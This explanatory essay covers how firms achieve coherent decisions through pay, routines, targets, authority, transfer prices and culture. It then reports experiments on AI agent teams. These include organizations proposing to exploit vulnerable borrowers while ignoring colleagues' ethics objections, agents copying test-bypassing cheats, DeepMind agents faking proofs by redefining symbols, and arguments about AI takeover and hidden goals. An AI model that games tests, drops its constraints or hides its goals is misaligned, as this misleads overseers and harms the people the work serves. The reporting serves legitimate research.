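Performance pay pays employees for their output and lets them decide how much to produce. The best-known case is Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate of about $20 for each piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44 percent and that profits also rose.

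Only about half of this gain came from people working harder or better. Lazear and Oyer (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, explain that the change reached different locations at different times, and that many installers worked under both systems. The same installer produced about 22 percent more on the piece rate. The rest came from turnover, as faster installers joined or stayed and slower ones left. Safelite didn't randomize who switched first, but Bruce Shearer later ran a randomized trial with Canadian tree planters and found that piece rates raised their output by about 20 percent.

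Piece rates can also make a firm more consistent. In Lazear's 1996 draft, the model has all hourly workers meet the same minimum standard, with no reason to exceed it. A slow installer's last window of the day might then take effort worth $30 to them, while a fast installer could have fitted one more for effort worth $10. On a piece rate of $20, the slow installer fits fewer windows and the fast one fits more, and both stop when another window would take effort worth $20 to them. This makes the firm more consistent even though their output differs more than before. At Safelite, the standard deviation of output rose from 1.41 to 1.58 windows a day. The guarantee left some inconsistency, because an installer who was going to earn the minimum anyway gained nothing from fitting another window.

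The obvious side effect is careless work. Safelite relied partly on peer pressure to prevent it. When a customer reported a defect, someone in the same shop had to redo the job without pay, and everyone knew who had done it badly. The company's computer system already tracked each installer's work, mainly to manage inventory. Most jobs are harder to measure. Lazear and Oyer describe a shoe manufacturer whose productivity fell but profits rose after it abandoned piece rates, though it changed much else at the same time.

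Unlike piece rates, quotas don't reward every unit equally. Beth Asch found in 1990 that US Navy recruiters, who had annual quotas, enlisted more people toward the end of their measurement year, much as the software salespeople timed their deals.

### Routines

Routines specify what employees should record, when to check it and what to do if something is wrong. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested such routines at large textile firms in India. Consultants spent several months helping randomly chosen plants adopt practices such as logging defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking stocks of yarn. The control plants received only a short diagnosis. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

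The owners didn't want untidy factories, but many hadn't heard of the practices or didn't believe they would be profitable, so the trial mostly corrected mistaken beliefs.

For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the directors lacked time. The routines therefore still depended on particular people, even though routines are supposed to reduce that dependence.

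The follow-up also provides some evidence about consistency. Few practices had spread from one firm to another, but many had spread between plants of the same firm. Sharing routines makes methods more alike but does not necessarily give everyone the same priorities, since two plants that both log their defects could still disagree about how much a defect matters.

### Targets and feedback

An organization can use targets to tell employees what level of performance it wants, and feedback to tell them how close they are. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2018) tested both on all 335 eligible captains at Virgin Atlantic over eight months in 2014. They measured whether captains loaded the right amount of fuel, used no more in flight than planned, and shut down at least one engine while taxiing to the gate.

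Before the trial, captains met the three standards on 42, 31 and 34 percent of flights. The airline expected them to get the fuel load right every time, because a standard formula determines it. Captains had the final say on all three, and the airline had never given them detailed information about their own fuel efficiency.

Gosnell and colleagues randomly divided the captains into four groups. All the captains knew the airline was measuring their fuel use. One group received nothing more, the second received monthly reports, the third also received personal targets, and the fourth could earn £10 for charity each time they met a target.

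Captains who knew only that someone was measuring them met the in-flight standard almost 50 percent more often than before, and the other two about 10 percent more often. This is a before-and-after comparison, because the unions insisted on telling everyone about the study. Among the randomized groups, reports alone added little. Captains with targets met the standards up to 28 percent more often than those without reports, and adding charity payments had no extra effect. Together the three treatments saved $6.1 million of fuel.

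The captains' behavior varied more after these gains. If captains meet a standard on a share p of flights, the chance that they meet it on only one of two randomly chosen flights is 2p(1 − p). When the in-flight rate rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent, this chance rose from 43 percent to 50 percent. It would fall below 43 percent only if captains met the standard on more than 69 percent of flights. Weather or air traffic justified some misses, so not all of this variation was inconsistency. But an organization that has only partly adopted a practice can be more effective and less uniform than it was before.

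Each captain also had a personal target, set 25 percentage points above the captain's own earlier rate, up to a maximum of 90 percent. Two captains who had met a standard on 20 percent and 60 percent of flights would still be 40 points apart if both hit their targets exactly. A single target for everyone would have aimed at consistency, though the weaker captain might have given up on it.

The trial caused no extra delays and the airline reported no fuel-related safety incidents, so there was no obvious sign that captains neglected goals outside their targets, which is the usual worry about targets. But Gosnell and colleagues lacked the detailed safety data needed to detect subtler changes. The more visible problem was that most of the benefit of targets and reports disappeared within six months of the last report. The improvement among captains who had only been monitored lasted longer,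 perhaps because they thought the airline was still watching.

### Authority

Hierarchy coordinates people by giving someone the right to decide when they disagree. A chief engineer who sets the dimensions of the joint between wing and fuselage lets two teams work separately for years, each knowing what the other will build. The wing team doesn't need to share the fuselage team's goals or know its problems. How well this works depends on whether the person with authority has the right information and motives.

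In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. About 600 officials bought everyday goods such as printer paper for public offices, and auditors had to approve their purchases before the government would pay. Some officials received more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a limit on the documents auditors could demand. Others could earn a bonus for getting good value, a third group received both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and the rest carried on as before.

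Autonomy reduced the prices officials paid by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average, and officials who received both did not do clearly better than those who received only autonomy. Autonomy helped most in districts where auditors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, while bonuses lowered prices where auditors approved purchases promptly. A bonus can lead an official to bargain harder, but it doesn't enable the official to speed up an auditor's approval, and suppliers who expect to wait months for payment charge more.

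Some of the auditors who were supposed to stop officials from wasting public money caused waste themselves. A supervisor is another agent, whose interests may be further from the organization's than those of the person being supervised. VoxDev's *Autonomy* suggests careful audits after the purchase instead, but warns that greater autonomy might eventually attract dishonest people to the job, which a trial of officials already in their posts couldn't detect.

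The government became more effective, and its purchases better served taxpayers' interests. The purchases may not have become more consistent, because average prices can fall while two offices still pay different amounts for the same kind of paper. Officials with more freedom might even differ more in what they pay.

### Internal prices and budgets

A firm can let its divisions make their own decisions and still coordinate them by setting a transfer price, the price one division pays another for its product. Suppose a boat company's engine division can make up to five engines this month, each harder to produce than the one before.

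| Engine | Extra cost to the engine division | Extra value to the boat division |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Second | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Third | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Fourth | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Fifth | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The company should make three engines, because a fourth would cost more than it is worth. Three engines are worth $1.5 million and cost $600,000, so the company gains $900,000. If head office sets the transfer price at $350,000, the engine division will want to sell exactly three and the boat division will want to buy the same number. Each manager considers only their own division's profit, but together they make the choice a single owner with full information would make. At $450,000 the boat division would buy only two, and at $250,000 the engine division would make only two. Either way, the company would gain only $800,000.

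The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the general rule in 1956. If the product has no outside market, the transfer price should equal the cost of making one more unit at the best level of output. If it has a competitive one, the transfer price should be the market price. For example, if anyone can buy or sell these engines for $250,000, the engine division should make two, the boat division should use four, and the company should buy the other two outside, for a total gain of $1 million.

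Without an outside market, head office has to learn the divisions' costs and values from managers who benefit from misreporting them. The engine division makes a profit of $450,000 at the right price but $600,000 at a price of $450,000, even though it sells fewer engines, so its manager has good reason to exaggerate costs. Holmström encountered the same problem at Ahlstrom.

Budgets need less information. Head office gives each division a fixed sum and lets it choose how to spend it. This controls total spending but not the return on the last dollar each division spends, so a firm that relies on budgets alone tends to use several hurdle rates at once. Annual budgets also encourage people to plan around deadlines. Lazear and Oyer describe job training centers whose budgets depended on their results. Managers timed those results near the end of each measurement period to raise their payouts,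 and the quality of the training suffered.

### One attitude to risk for a whole company

A transfer price gives divisions a common value for an engine. An oil company also needs a common attitude to risk, since most of its exploration projects may lose money and a few may make very large profits. Without one, its managers can differ widely in how much risk they accept. Walls (1990), in *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal*, observed that many oil companies calculated a project's average return and then allowed for risk informally or by intuition.

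Phillips Petroleum tried to replace intuition with an explicit utility function. Walls, Morahan and Dyer developed software called DISCOVERY for one of the company's exploration divisions and describe it in *Decision Analysis of Exploration Opportunities in the Onshore US at Phillips Petroleum* (1995). Managers used it to evaluate projects with one consistent policy on risk, rank them, choose what share of each to take, and stay within the division's budget.

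The standard way to do this is to choose a single number R, the company's risk tolerance. It is roughly the largest sum for which the company would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R. If a project yields xᵢ with probability pᵢ, its certainty equivalent, meaning the sure amount that would be just as good, is

−R × ln(p₁e^(−x₁/R) + p₂e^(−x₂/R) + …).

This is expected-utility maximization with an exponential utility function. In an invented example, a company has a drilling prospect with a 30 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 70 percent chance of losing $30 million. The company can drill alone or sell part of the project to partners.

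| Share kept | Average gain | Certainty equivalent if R is $100 million | Certainty equivalent if R is $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $9.0 million | −$5.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 50 percent | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | $3.4 million |
| 25 percent | $2.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |

A manager with the lower tolerance should keep about a quarter of the project, and one with the higher tolerance should keep all of it. If two divisions of one company had these different tolerances and each found such a prospect, their shares would add up to 125 percent of one project. The company could get the same average gain by keeping 62.5 percent of each project, and if the two wells' results were independent, the variance of the total would be about a quarter lower. Using a single risk tolerance in both divisions would avoid the extra variance.

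Phillips later developed consistent methods for analyzing risk, including companywide analysis of all its exploration projects. People designed its expected-utility calculations, put them into software and persuaded a division to use them, so the calculations didn't emerge from competition or from the managers' natural habits. But the account comes from the people who built the software, and it has no comparison group to show whether the company earned more as a result.

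A common risk tolerance makes a company's decisions more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that they reflect what shareholders want. Shareholders who own small stakes in hundreds of companies may care much less about a dry well than the managers who set the risk tolerance. If so, the company will be consistently too cautious. Fixed division budgets can also keep money from going to the best projects, even if everyone evaluates them the same way.

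Researchers can also estimate a utility function from a company's decisions, as Walls and Dyer (1996) did for petroleum companies in *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance*. The function usefully summarizes how willing the company has been to take risks, but being able to estimate one is little evidence of coherence, because a company with one cautious division and one reckless one would also get an estimate, somewhere between the two.

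### Shared purpose and culture

All these devices need someone to specify in advance what to measure, price or decide. David Kreps, an economist at Stanford, argued in a 1990 essay that culture helps when nobody can do this. If employees and customers cannot foresee every situation, they have to trust the firm to treat them fairly when something unexpected happens. They will trust it only if they have some idea of what it would consider fair, and a simple, widely known principle can give them that idea.

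The firm keeps its word because its reputation is worth more than the gain from breaking it. Lazear and Oyer give the example of Wall Street firms that base year-end bonuses largely on managers' judgment. A firm could announce that nobody had earned one. Suppose this would save $50 million now but cost $10 million a year in lost effort, starting next year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the lost effort is worth $100 million today if the firm expects to last indefinitely, so it should pay the bonuses. If the firm expected to close in three years, the loss would be only about $25 million, and employees would be right to worry that it wouldn't pay.

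A principle of this kind can make scattered decisions consistent. If a store's rule is to accept every return without argument, clerks in 200 branches will treat the same customer the same way without asking head office. Kreps's argument implies that they should sometimes follow the rule even when doing so is a mistake, such as when the customer is obviously cheating, because exceptions make the principle harder for others to recognize.

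Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson argued in 2012 that informal understandings between managers and workers help explain why companies struggle to copy their most successful rivals. At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a defect can pull a cord to call for help, which may stop the line. Another carmaker can install the cord in a day, but its workers won't pull it unless they believe managers will thank them and know which problems are worth stopping for. Gibbons and Henderson call these requirements credibility and clarity, and both take time to build.

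There is less experimental evidence for shared purpose than for pay or routines. Virgin Atlantic's charity payments were one attempt to appeal to something other than self-interest. Captains who could earn them reported job satisfaction 6.5 percent higher than the monitored group's, but they saved no more fuel than captains who had only targets. Helping a charity is different from believing in the airline, so this is a weak test of culture. Lazear and Oyer also point out that people who enjoy their work still want to stop at some point, which may be earlier than the firm would like.

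## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Firms use pay and culture partly because employees have interests of their own. A team of AI agents may need these less, since every member can be a copy of the same language model, with no wages or career to consider. Researchers can also compare how one copy and a team of copies do the same task, which shows the effect of organization when the model stays the same. This comparison is rarely possible with people.

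### The same model alone and in an organization

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI organizations with individual agents on 12 tasks. They define an AI organization as several agents that have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. Their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

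Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. The bank says that its most profitable customers, who bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, often come from poor households and minority communities and tend to refinance or pay late fees. In the organization, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a single proposal. The lone agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine the discussion.

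Other AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, meaning how well they fit the constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. One agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans instead, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. One organization scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics after it proposed finding customers through low-income ZIP codes, encouraging them to refinance, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

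The other two tasks were software projects, which Shen and colleagues scored by running the finished code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, but false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The table shows the organizations' average scores minus those of lone agents, in points out of 100, for Opus 4.1 and its successor.

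| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

Lone agents refused more often, and refusals received the highest ethics score. But excluding refusals only reduced Opus 4.1's consulting gap between lone agents and organizations from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the seven-point scale. Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lone agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the organizations' 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

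The transcripts suggested two causes. When a manager agent divided up the work, agents given narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, didn't consider who might be hurt. Lone agents, which saw the whole problem, always did. Agents also contradicted each other. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False stories made up 88 percent of that organization's recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a lone agent.

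The other cause was that objections had no effect. In the consulting tasks, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to favor misinformation and did not mention that the two conflicted.

The organizations therefore served the client's business goal better but followed the developer's rules less closely. Whether this made them more faithful depends on whose goal is official. They also read the client's goal narrowly. The news assignment itself limited misinformation to 5 percent of recommendations, so an organization that reached 88 percent had ignored part of its instructions in pursuit of views.

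Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that a supervising agent, like an employer, can't see everything its subordinates have read or how they reasoned, and that the subordinates may have goals of their own. The agents in Shen and colleagues' main experiments weren't given conflicting goals, though. Scattered information and poor communication seem to have been enough to cause problems, as in Marschak's theory of teams.

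The lower ethics scores alone are not evidence of incoherence. The mismatch between the documentation and the code is better evidence, though it comes from a single run. Shen and colleagues found another sign when they built 90 consulting organizations from ordinary agents, agents told to ignore ethics, or both. In every organization that no other could beat on one score without doing worse on the other, the agents were all of one kind. The mixed organizations gave up some of one goal without getting as much as they could of the other, which is what happens when an organization trades one goal for the other at inconsistent rates. But a few unusually good proposals could determine which of the 90 were unbeaten.

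With Opus 4.5, the gap between lone agents and organizations nearly closed in the consulting and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Two OpenAI models mostly showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini's organizations were often less effective than a lone agent because their members had trouble formatting emails correctly. Dividing work therefore doesn't always make a system drop its constraints, even in tasks that Shen and colleagues designed to set business against ethics.

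### Cheating that spreads

In those organizations, agents that behaved well failed to correct the others. Bad behavior can also spread to agents that would have behaved well alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents running this model worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

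Agents in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team members cheated in 4 of 68 without it. The first-round cheating came more from the wording of the instructions than from being in a team.

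Many agents copied cheats even after the cheats had been rejected. An agent that sees an accepted cheat might reasonably conclude that the people in charge don't mind, but that doesn't fully explain the copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A cheat in the file also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

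Two teams of identical agents with the same instructions can therefore behave very differently because a member of one team happened to cheat early. The timing of warnings also matters. When the file didn't show whether the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it, but only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

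Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent. In networks that worked on a different problem, no other agent cheated. Whether agents copied a cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Cheating mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes.

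Cheating also arose without a planted cheater when 100 Google DeepMind agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the trick. The website tbreak reports that about 24 percent of the agents resisted by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

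The evidence from deployed systems is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behavior from a message board, though they may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### When more agents help

Many agent teams fail because they are badly organized. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of seven systems at work. About 44 percent of the failures came from the design of the system, 32 percent from breakdowns between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it, and 24 percent from poor checking of the results. Better designs improved some teams' results. But the models were older and weaker than today's, and a count of failures doesn't show whether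 a single agent would have done better.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team shared roughly the computing budget of one agent. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator raised the average score from 35 to 63 percent, because several agents could look through news and company filings at once. On tasks that involved crafting objects in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agents. The single agents succeeded 57 percent of the time, the best teams 35 percent and the worst 17 percent.

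Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A lone agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the object. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the object, although the first two jobs take almost no work. Messages between the agents use up much of the budget. Coase thought the cost of organizing limits the size of firms, and agent teams seem to face a similar limit. Kim and colleagues found extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier research also blamed the limits of large teams on duplicated work and agents that think too much alike.

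These comparisons show what happens when a team divides a fixed budget. If computing power instead grows with the number of agents, the team can try more approaches at once, which is most useful when someone can tell which ones worked.

Mathematical proofs suit large teams because a computer can check them. The group can succeed even if many of its agents follow bad ideas or contradict one another, as long as one line of work passes the check. Such a group could be effective without being consistent, but it would need a sound checker, which the DeepMind agents didn't have.

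### Critics with a veto

Most work has no proof checker, so some designers have other agents check it. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system of more than 50 agents built by their company, Isotopes AI. Planners push for completeness, executors for practicality and critics for correctness. The system sets its standards before the work begins, an agent can't approve code it wrote, and a critic can veto work that doesn't meet the standards. They report that in 522 customer sessions, the system caught over 90 percent of errors before the user saw them, at an extra cost of 38.6 percent. The company is reporting on its own product, and the error figure can't include errors that everyone missed.

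Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use "coherence" to mean that the parts form a unified whole. They try to achieve it by releasing only work that every rival accepts. Coherence in this sense differs from having one stable set of values. If a planner prefers one report and a critic prefers another, and each can block the other's choice, the team has no ranking of the two. It may keep whichever it started with, or produce nothing. The vetoes could still make its work much more reliable, just as a court that requires large majorities avoids contradictions by sometimes reaching no verdict.

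Reviewers helped much less in Shen and colleagues' software organizations, where they were fellow programmers who often just ran the existing tests and approved the work. Vaid's reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but other agents could still copy the rejected code. A veto may therefore work best if the reviewer has a clear standard and the team never sees rejected work, though Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

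Hierarchy seems to help in some cases. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huang and colleagues planted faulty agents in several kinds of team. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams and by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in two other kinds. Criticism among equals can backfire. In a case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), pressure to agree led a team to abandon a correct minority view.

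### What a test of coherence would need

All these experiments measure how well teams work or follow rules. There appears to be no published test of whether a team of AI agents has transitive preferences, keeps to its plans over time or satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Researchers have run such tests on single models, as in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a single model's inconsistent choices can look like a mixture of several consistent rankings.

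Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on joint choices, in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. They paired 800 agents, all running the same Llama model, and gave them cautious, neutral or bold personalities. Each agent chose how far to venture for food on a scale from 1 to 9, with larger rewards and more danger from predators farther out. The pair then went to the midpoint of its members' choices. Both members tended to shift their choices toward their partner's, as people do, but the more cautious agent shifted more, whereas among people the bolder one does.

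Cautious agents had averaged 3.1 alone, and bold ones 7.2. Pairs with one of each averaged 5.9, bolder than the midpoint of 5.1, so a pair's attitude to risk was not simply the average of its members' attitudes. But a pair can be bolder than expected and still be consistent. To test the independence axiom, researchers would need to give each pair two choices that the axiom connects, as Baillon and colleagues did with their groups of students.

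Time consistency would be harder to test, because agents often change their minds after reading each other's reasoning. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three agents working on a mathematical problem answer 17, 17 and 13. A team that stopped there would answer 17, but another round of discussion might produce a different majority. That change wouldn't be time inconsistency if the agents had read a new argument, so a test would have to keep new arguments out.

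Some inconsistency in a team's choices could come from its individual members. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group-voting problem. The models chose one option 4.3 percent of the time under one wording and 68.8 percent under the other. If five agents answered independently at those rates and decided by majority vote, the team would choose that option less than 0.1 percent of the time under the first wording and about 82 percent under the second, so voting would increase the inconsistency.

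Discussion might instead make a team look more coherent by making its members more alike. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites evidence that agents playing political roles drift back toward their model's usual opinions, and that groups of AI agents converge more strongly than groups of people. If all the members rank the options the same way, majority voting can't produce a cycle. If a hospital used separate agents to represent patients, nurses and accountants, the team's choices might then be transitive even though the agents no longer represented any of those groups.

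## Arguments from human organizations to AI systems

With no direct test of whether AI teams choose coherently, some people have turned to firms and governments for evidence about how advanced AI will behave. Their argument can run as follows:

1. Large organizations can do far more than any individual, and many are under strong pressure to perform.
2. They still don't choose like expected-utility maximizers.
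3. So capability and pressure don't guarantee coherence.
4. So a highly capable AI system need not be a coherent maximizer either.

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every capable system under pressure becomes coherent. The insurance company whose underwriters typically disagreed by 55 percent is a fair candidate. But predicting that AI systems will be incoherent requires showing that they share whatever makes organizations incoherent. Some people also claim that incoherent AI would be less dangerous, which needs a separate argument.

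### Corporations and the case for AI risk

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses corporations to test a common argument that AI could end humanity. The argument is that very capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most goals they might have would be disastrous for people, and that the systems would be able to take control. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that the argument still mostly works. Pursuing goals is useful to a corporation, nobody knows how to give one human values, and a large one has more brainpower and money than any person. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much.

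Grace mentions three possible reasons why corporations are fairly safe: they consist of people, who can restrain them; they aren't smart enough; or they aren't coherent enough. Anyone who gives one of these reasons then has to show that advanced AI would be different. Grace does not claim that AI must also be incoherent.

Grace has other reasons to doubt that AI systems will be maximizers. A maximizer of Walmart's profits would use any effective method, even manipulating people's brains with nanotechnology. A system that behaved like someone trying to make Walmart profitable would only make plans and forecasts. Customers might prefer the second kind, just as many employers prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

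An incoherent system might also fail to repair itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency about oranges and pears, and lowers its value for oranges to match pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle.

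*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, notes that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any corporation. Governments are a less reassuring comparison for AI systems. A powerful organization can be dangerous because it lacks coherence, as when Soviet officers shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission.

### Where corporations differ from advanced AI

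In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that organizations are incoherent, writing that neither corporations nor the people in them meet the conditions of the theorems that imply expected-utility maximization. He still rejects the comparison with AI because he thinks corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go little better than its strongest player.

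Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and that many companies are worse strategists than their own chief executives. If he is right, the first premise is weaker than it looks, and organizations are poor evidence about AI systems that are far better at strategy than any human.

He lists several other differences. An advanced AI might think much faster than people, improve its own basic algorithms, and apply one large mind to a problem that a company would have to divide among employees. It might also run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. A company's managers have interests of their own, which limit what they will do for it. For example, assassinating a rival's chief executive might benefit the company, but the managers would risk prison.

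Perfect cooperation between copies is an assumption, though. In one of Shen and colleagues' software runs, copies of the same model worked against each other.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

If organizations become less coherent as they become smarter, AI systems might too. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 14 scientists, most with a background in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them each listed examples from one category (AI models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments). Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, considering how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behavior and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior."

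The organizations ranked as smarter also tended to be ranked as less coherent, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models. The participants had not been told the hypothesis, and none of them ranked both qualities. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein warns that they may have understood the question differently. A company with 100 products might seem to have no single utility function even if it makes every trade-off at a consistent rate.

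Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that smarter things may only look less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions. The choice of organizations could also have contributed to the result. If organizations become well known for being either clever or well run, those that are neither won't come to mind. Among the rest, the less clever ones will then tend to be well run, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

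The survey is therefore much weaker evidence about organizations than the price records and noise audits. Sohl-Dickstein proposes a more objective measure, the share of an organization's money, staff or time that goes to activities unrelated to its mission. But this would mainly measure how closely an organization keeps to its mission, rather than how consistent it is.

In the rankings, however, organizations, people, animals and AI models each followed a different trend line, and Sohl-Dickstein wonders whether internal rules might make an organization more coherent than its members would be alone. If so, that would be a reason to expect teams of AI models to be more coherent than single models.

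### The "hot mess" experiments

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele and colleagues on the experiments that split AI models' errors into bias and variance. They called variance's share of the error incoherence:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For coding tasks, they ran each model 30 times and recorded which tests its programs passed. The table applies the formula to a single test.

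| Runs that pass the test | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 percent |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90 percent |

A model that always fails has no incoherence, while one that nearly always passes has a great deal.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, coding and questions about safety. Their clearest finding was that models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the result.

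In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

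In their accompanying article, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes both the measure and this conclusion. An extremely capable model that made almost no errors would count as highly incoherent if those few were scattered, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. An AI hiding its real goals could also look scattered but friendly during the tests. A comment on the critique adds that varied behavior can be a sign of skill, since the best strategy in some games is partly random.

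A reply on the paper's behalf agreed with some of these points and proposed the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency." The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. One defender of the research argued that a very capable AI with a wrong goal should usually fail the same way each time, so scattered failures are still slight evidence against that danger.

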